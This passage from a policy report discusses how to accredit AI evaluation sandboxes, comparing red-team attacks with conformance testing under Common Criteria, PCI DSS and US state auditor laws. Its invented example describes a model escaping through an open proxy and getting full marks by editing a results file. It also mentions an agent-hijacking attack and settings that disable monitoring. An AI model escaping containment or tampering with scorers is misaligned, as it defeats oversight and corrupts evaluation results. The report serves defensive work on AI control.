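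*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes this estimate as a conservative upper bound, because some flaws seen once are ordinary flaws that happened not to recur. However, it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 reports averaged 8.1%, against a true value of 7.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the simulated samples. A laboratory that wants a reliable upper bound therefore has to add a margin for chance.

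Flaws that appear together can instead make the estimate too high. If one agent breaks through an inner barrier and finds all four once-seen flaws behind it, the simple formula still gives 2%, although only one run in 200 found anything that the others missed. Lee and Böhme count the runs that contain a once-seen item instead of the items themselves, which here gives 0.5%. On real programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of the standard estimate.

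If an attacker learns as it goes, an estimate based on its early runs can instead be too low, because its chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examined this problem in fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs. It found that an engineer who relied on the standard estimate might need to keep fuzzing for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. AI agents that share notes also learn from earlier attempts, so the 2% is more trustworthy if the 200 runs were separate.

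Good-Turing estimation is little help when an attack has found nothing, because the formula then gives zero. Fuzzing researchers instead count the parts of the program that each input reaches. If new inputs still often reach new code, they may also reach new errors. A laboratory could similarly record every service an attacker contacts and every kind of weakness it tries. If the attacker was still trying new things in the last hundred runs, it would be too early to stop. Otherwise, it has probably run out of ideas, though a different attacker might have others.

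The discovery rate over time may also help estimate how many flaws remain. Software reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures found so far and extrapolate it to a total. They use patterns like OpenAI's reported decline in discoveries during its autumn campaign. But a smaller budget can also reduce discoveries, so the decline is hard to interpret without a record of how much effort went into each stage.

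### When a result lapses

Each of these figures describes one attacker and one version of the environment. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate a snapshot and explain that one defect can hide others until someone repairs it. The repair that follows a successful attack may therefore expose code that the attack never reached. BenchJack's later rounds found new exploits after the first repairs, which is a reason to count again after every round.

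A changed setting can open a route that did not exist during the attack, as may have happened with OpenAI's DNS fault in September. Updating a dependency (outside software that the environment relies on) replaces tested code with untested code, but skipping the update may leave a known flaw in place. A result can also become outdated while the environment stays the same. Once someone publishes a vulnerability in one of the environment's components, a model that could not have discovered the flaw may be able to look it up or learn about it in training.

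Old results also show less when the system under test is new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that an estimate of remaining risk covers an attacker whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose search tool is no more efficient. Three hundred failed attacks by last year's model are evidence about that model, but they set no limit on the success rate of a better one.

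Retesting everything after each small change would take a lot of work, so laboratories will want to reuse some of their earlier evidence. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work on doing this for systems that replace an older system or move to a new setting. The old evidence can support a claim about the new situation if there is a good argument that failure is no more likely there. A laboratory may be able to make that argument if it has only removed an unused service from its sandbox, but it will struggle to if it has rewritten the package proxy. For a new model, it would have to argue that the model is no better at escaping than the old one, often before it has measured the new model's ability to escape.

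Without such an argument, the laboratory should not add up failures from different versions. One hundred failed attacks on each of three versions give a limit of about 3% for each version, not the 1% limit that 300 failed attacks on a single version would give.

*Assurances in Software Testing* recommends that a security certificate clearly state the conditions under which its guarantees hold. For an evaluation sandbox, these would include the attacking model, its budget and goals, where it started, the version of each component, and the systems that may later run there. The laboratory can replay its old successful attacks after each change, which is an easy way to check whether a repaired flaw has returned. The certificate also needs an expiry date, in case a change goes unnoticed.

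## Whether an attack can replace conformance testing in accreditation

An attack with a stated attacker, budget and expiry date gives an accrediting body something definite to judge. A laboratory that has paid for a large attack may ask the body to accept the attack instead of conformance tests, because doing both costs more and delays the evaluation.

The invented bug-repair environment shows what the accreditation body would lose by accepting an attack in place of conformance testing. Suppose the laboratory closes the two routes its attacking model found, repeats the attack and submits the result. The model fails to escape or manipulate the scorer, and the body accredits the environment. But the credentials still last thirty days, and the logging machine still keeps records for only one day. If a later system escapes by a route the attacker missed, it could keep using a stolen credential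 for weeks, and operators could reconstruct only the last day of its activity.

If the accreditation body accepts the inspection instead, the laboratory passes all five requirements by shortening the credentials and lengthening the log history. The body would then have accredited an environment where the proxy still forwards messages to the outside world and a system can still get full marks by altering the results file.

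In this example the second mistake is worse, because the tests would be unsafe and misleading from the first day. But that ranking depends on the attacker being good enough to find both routes. If the attacker is weaker, relying on the attack alone could leave all four faults in the environment.

### How Common Criteria separates testing from attack

Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, requires evidence from both functional tests and vulnerability assessment. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which sets out the minimum work an evaluator must do, puts the two in separate classes.

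In the functional tests, the evaluator checks whether the product behaves as specified. In the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator looks for flaws and tests whether an attacker could exploit them where the product will be used. At the lowest levels, this assessment starts with a search of public information for known weaknesses, and at higher levels with a structured analysis of the design. The evaluator is not allowed to assume at this stage that the design or the software is correct.

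Attacks and conformance testing still help each other. Evaluators note possible weaknesses they find during other tasks and attack them later. For example, an inspector reading the settings of the bug-repair laboratory's proxy might notice that it accepts more than package requests, even though no requirement covers this. An accreditor that dropped the inspection would lose such leads.

The same division applies when a manufacturer builds a product on a certified component. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) lists separate requirements for testing the combined product's functions and for assessing its vulnerabilities. An evaluation environment also combines other people's products, so a certificate for its virtual machine software would not cover the whole environment.

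Common Criteria rates each attack by the effort it takes. The evaluator gives points for five factors and adds them up.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few people know |
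| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

A total of up to 9 points counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 24 as high. The product's developer claims resistance up to one of these levels, and the product fails if a single attack at or below that level succeeds. If the developer claims high resistance, a successful attack worth 21 points fails the product, but one worth 25 does not.

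Suppose the attacking model found the open proxy in two days (1 point), with the skill of one human expert (6 points) and with unlimited access and standard tools (0 points). The total is 7, so the environment would fail at every level. If the model had also needed source code that the laboratory shares only within certain teams, that requirement would add 7 points and make the attack moderate. An environment that claimed only enhanced-basic resistance would then pass.

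This lets an accreditor interpret attacks in which the laboratory helped the model, because the help counts towards the attack's difficulty score. Public source code adds no points, however, so giving the model that code would not excuse a flaw in an open-source component.

According to the methodology, its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adapts the factors to smartcards. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* suggests values for systems that keep programs with different security needs apart on one machine, which is close to what a sandbox does. An accreditor of AI environments would need its own version.

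### Encryption modules, payment cards and testing laboratories

FIPS 140-3, the standard the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data), relies more on conformance testing than Common Criteria does. An accredited laboratory runs published tests for one of four security levels, and the two governments review its report before they validate the module. Some of the tests are physical attacks, but unlike Common Criteria, the standard does not require an open-ended search for unknown flaws. The validation applies to a named version and normally lasts five years.

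PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires a penetration test at least every twelve months and after any significant change. The organisation must fix any exploitable flaws and repeat the test to confirm the fixes. Its own staff may run the test if they are qualified and independent of the people responsible for the system. A good result does not exempt the organisation from the standard's many other requirements, such as keeping audit logs for at least twelve months.

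ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories rather than to the products they test. It requires impartiality, competent staff, suitable methods and records that would let someone repeat a test under conditions close to the original. Laboratories must also monitor their results, where possible by comparing them with those of other laboratories. An accreditor could adapt this comparison to firms that attack sandboxes by giving two firms identical copies of a sandbox with planted flaws and comparing what they find.

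None of these schemes lets an attack replace the conformance tests. This is only moderate evidence against allowing it, because their designers had to plan around scarce human attackers, and AI models make large attacks much cheaper.

### Where AI environments differ

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer and the evaluator agree beforehand on how capable an attacker to assume. An accreditor of AI environments often cannot do this, because the attacker is the system under test and nobody has measured its ability yet.

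A new model can also lower a flaw's rating on the points scale. Suppose a flaw takes a human expert three weeks to exploit (4 points for time and 6 for expertise), with moderate access (4) and specialised tools (4). The total is 18, which is moderate. Then a developer releases a model that can do the same work in a day for a user with no expertise. Access for less than a day scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the total falls to 1, which is basic. The environment has not changed, but it no longer resists the attackers it was claimed to resist. The methodology accounts for freely available tools that reduce the expertise an attack needs, but a general model could lower the ratings of many flaws at once.

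A certificate covers a fixed version, so it suits a smartcard better than an environment that engineers change every week. An accreditor could limit this problem by certifying a small boundary that rarely changes, such as the barrier around a computing cluster, and requiring automatic checks on everything inside it.

The older schemes cover scoring integrity least well. A Common Criteria evaluator could test whether a system can tamper with the scorer's files, because that is an ordinary security property. But a security certificate would not cover measurement problems, such as whether an answer in the version history makes a programming test meaningless.

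### The argument that an attack tests the outcome

People who would replace conformance testing with an attack can still argue that a firewall rule matters to an accreditor only because it helps contain the AI system, and that an attack tests containment directly. An attack also tests the combined effect of parts that an inspector checks one at a time.

This is a strong argument for letting an attack decide that an environment is unfit. A verified escape is enough to refuse accreditation, whatever the inspector found. But to approve an environment, the accreditation body would have to rely on a failed attack, which only puts an upper bound on how often that particular attacker is likely to succeed.

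An attack could also replace some individual requirements. If a rule exists only to prevent escapes, a laboratory could use a different barrier and show that it withstands the attack. PCI DSS similarly lets an organisation meet the stated objective of many requirements with a control of its own design if an assessor tests it. The accreditor would have to decide which rules qualify. A rule that limits administrator rights may also reduce the damage after an escape, so a failed attack would not make it redundant.

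### Whether another assessor would reach the same verdict

The result of an attack depends on when the attacker stops. In July 2025, a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team at first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities impossible to exploit. After more analysis, it combined the two with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time.

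If the team had stopped after its first analysis, its report would have described two harmless flaws. The target was a public product, but the same could happen with a sandbox. Common Criteria warns evaluators about such combinations, because flaws that each look hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating.

More detailed instructions can reduce differences between assessors. The Common Criteria technical community for network devices (ND iTC) publishes evaluation activities that replace parts of the general methodology with more specific instructions. These activities are meant to give developers, evaluators and users a common understanding of what an evaluator tests and how deeply. An accreditor could similarly set the goals, starting points and minimum budget for an attack on a sandbox.

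Common Criteria also separates tasks by how much judgment they require. To "check" something is to reach a verdict by simple comparison, without expertise, while to "examine" it is to analyse it as an expert. Two assessors should nearly always agree on a check. An attack always involves examination, even with a fixed budget.

Successful attacks are easier to repeat than failed ones, because the attacker can save the steps and a second assessor can run them on another copy of the sandbox. To repeat a failed attack, the assessor needs the same model, which its developer may have changed or withdrawn. An accreditation body could require two attacks, one by the strongest model available and one by a fixed open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. The open-weight model would probably find less, but different assessors could use the same attacker.

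### Duties that an attack leaves untested

An accreditor could extend an attack to test some duties that a model told only to escape would ignore. For example, the attacking model could try to delete its own log entries. It could also set off an alert at a time the operators don't know in advance, so that the accreditor can measure how long they take to stop the run. This would be a more realistic shutdown test than one the operators expect.

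A two-day attack cannot show that the logs will still exist in three months, that someone reviewed the threat model after the last change, that a named person has authority to stop a run at night, or that the records link each score to the environment that produced it. *Securing AI testing environments* also asks organisations to use lessons from incidents to improve later tests. An accreditor can assess this only by reading records and talking to staff.

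Checking these duties takes few resources compared with a large attack, so dropping the checks would save little. This is true even if the duties are less important than containment, as supporters of substitution could argue. They may be right about a test in which an escape would be catastrophic.

### Who owns the attacking model

If the strongest attacker is an unreleased model, the accreditor depends on the model's developer, which may also be the organisation seeking accreditation. The developer controls access to the model, can choose how much computing power to provide and may have a say in what the accreditor publishes.

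Outside evaluations of models already involve such conditions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without some of its safeguards, and gave METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

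METR stated these conditions at the top of the post so readers could take them into account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study with four AI companies, went further by stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A report on an attacked sandbox could include a similar statement.

A conformance test also depends on the developer, which has to give the inspector access. But it depends less on the developer than an attack does, because the inspector can run a fixed script without borrowing a frontier model.

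One compromise would be to follow PCI DSS, which separates the people who attack a system from the assessor who reviews the evidence. The developer could run the attack with its own model, while an outside assessor chooses the goals, plants secret flaws in the copy and reads the transcripts. The assessor would still have to consider whether the developer had used its strongest model and given it an adequate budget.

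### What an attack record should contain

The accreditor needs a record of the attack, whoever runs it. Common Criteria requires enough detail for someone to reconstruct the work later. The table shows such a record for the bug-repair environment, with invented entries.

| Entry | What the record should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The version of each component, the settings in force and how the copy differs from the live system | Build 41; the copy contains no real passwords |
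| Attacking model | The exact checkpoint, its safeguards and its scaffolding | A named checkpoint with reduced refusals, running as one agent |
| Goals and access | What the model had to achieve, where it started and what it received | Send a message outside; get full marks while the program is broken. Ordinary command line, no source code |
| Budget | Time, tokens and number of separate attempts | One attempt with two days of computing time and 100 million tokens |
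| Findings | Successes, suspected flaws and failed attempts | Two successes, through the proxy and the results file; no administrator rights |
| Repairs | What changed, when, and who approved it | The proxy refuses everything except approved packages; the scorer reads results from a separate machine |
| Retest | The repeated attacks, a fresh search and who ran them | Both old attacks fail; another team's two-day search finds nothing |
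| Expiry | A date, and any events that end the approval earlier | Ninety days, any change to the proxy or scorer, or a more capable system under test |

The record should include failed attempts because they show which parts of the environment the model tested. If it spent both days trying to gain administrator rights, the result would provide little evidence about the network.

Publishing the full findings could help someone attack a similar environment, so a public version could name the class of each flaw and the result, while the accreditor keeps the rest. California's SB 813, signed into law in September 2026, has a comparable rule for reports by independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may remove information to protect cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify what it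 removed as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A repair and a retest need separate entries because a developer can complete a repair without a retest. For example, in a pilot review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research found, among other problems, two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The researchers had not verified OpenAI's patches.

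There is no evidence that those patches failed, but an accreditor should still record such flaws as "repaired according to the developer" and leave the retest entry blank. BenchJack's later rounds showed that the retest should include a fresh search as well as the old attacks.

An evaluator may discover a fault after it has delivered its results. A commentary in SC Media proposes keeping records of each run, which it compares to receipts. These would include the permitted targets, the model's safeguards and whether other customers shared the environment. Contracts would require the evaluator to notify customers of a serious defect in any system their runs had used, even if it came to light during another customer's test. The contracts would also let customers ask which of their past runs the defect had affected.

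These rights would have been useful after the fault in Irregular's scenario, which affected several customers. They resemble the duty in ISO/IEC 17025 to consider the effect of faulty work on earlier results and, where necessary, to inform customers and recall the work, so an accreditor could base its rule on an established one. Someone would still need the logs to find out whether a system had taken advantage of the fault, so the evaluator should keep them as long as customers rely on the results.

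### What auditor laws require of test environments

New US state laws regulate audits of AI developers but barely cover the environments in which developers test their models. Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance.

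Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require an independent audit.

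How closely an auditor looks at a sandbox may depend on what the developer has promised. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the safety framework that each large developer must publish, covering cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and risks from using models internally. An auditor could ask for attack records if the developer says it attacks each sandbox before a high-risk test, but would have much less to check if the developer promises only "secure" testing.

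California's SB 813 is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The law sets no requirements for test environments, and the minimum criteria concern AI systems or models "in operation". But applicants must describe the technologies and methods they plan to use, and the agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend or end a designation. The agency could use these provisions to ask how an organisation secures its own tests.

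The agency must also consider whether an organisation is operationally independent of the developer it assesses. The law does not specify whether borrowing that developer's unreleased model for an attack would count as dependence. The organisation may accept payment at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

A second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not seek a job with the company being audited during the audit, or accept an audit if a financial interest would be likely to impair the auditor's independence. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law, so an attack on a sandbox would count as one only if it assessed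 such a control.

As of December 2026, these laws provide for auditors of AI developers and systems, but not for a body that accredits evaluation environments. The CREST standard launched in 2026 accredits testing companies rather than individual sandboxes. A private scheme or another country's rules could still provide for accrediting sandboxes. But under the Illinois and California laws, a developer could pass an audit even if no one had formally declared its sandbox fit for a particular test.
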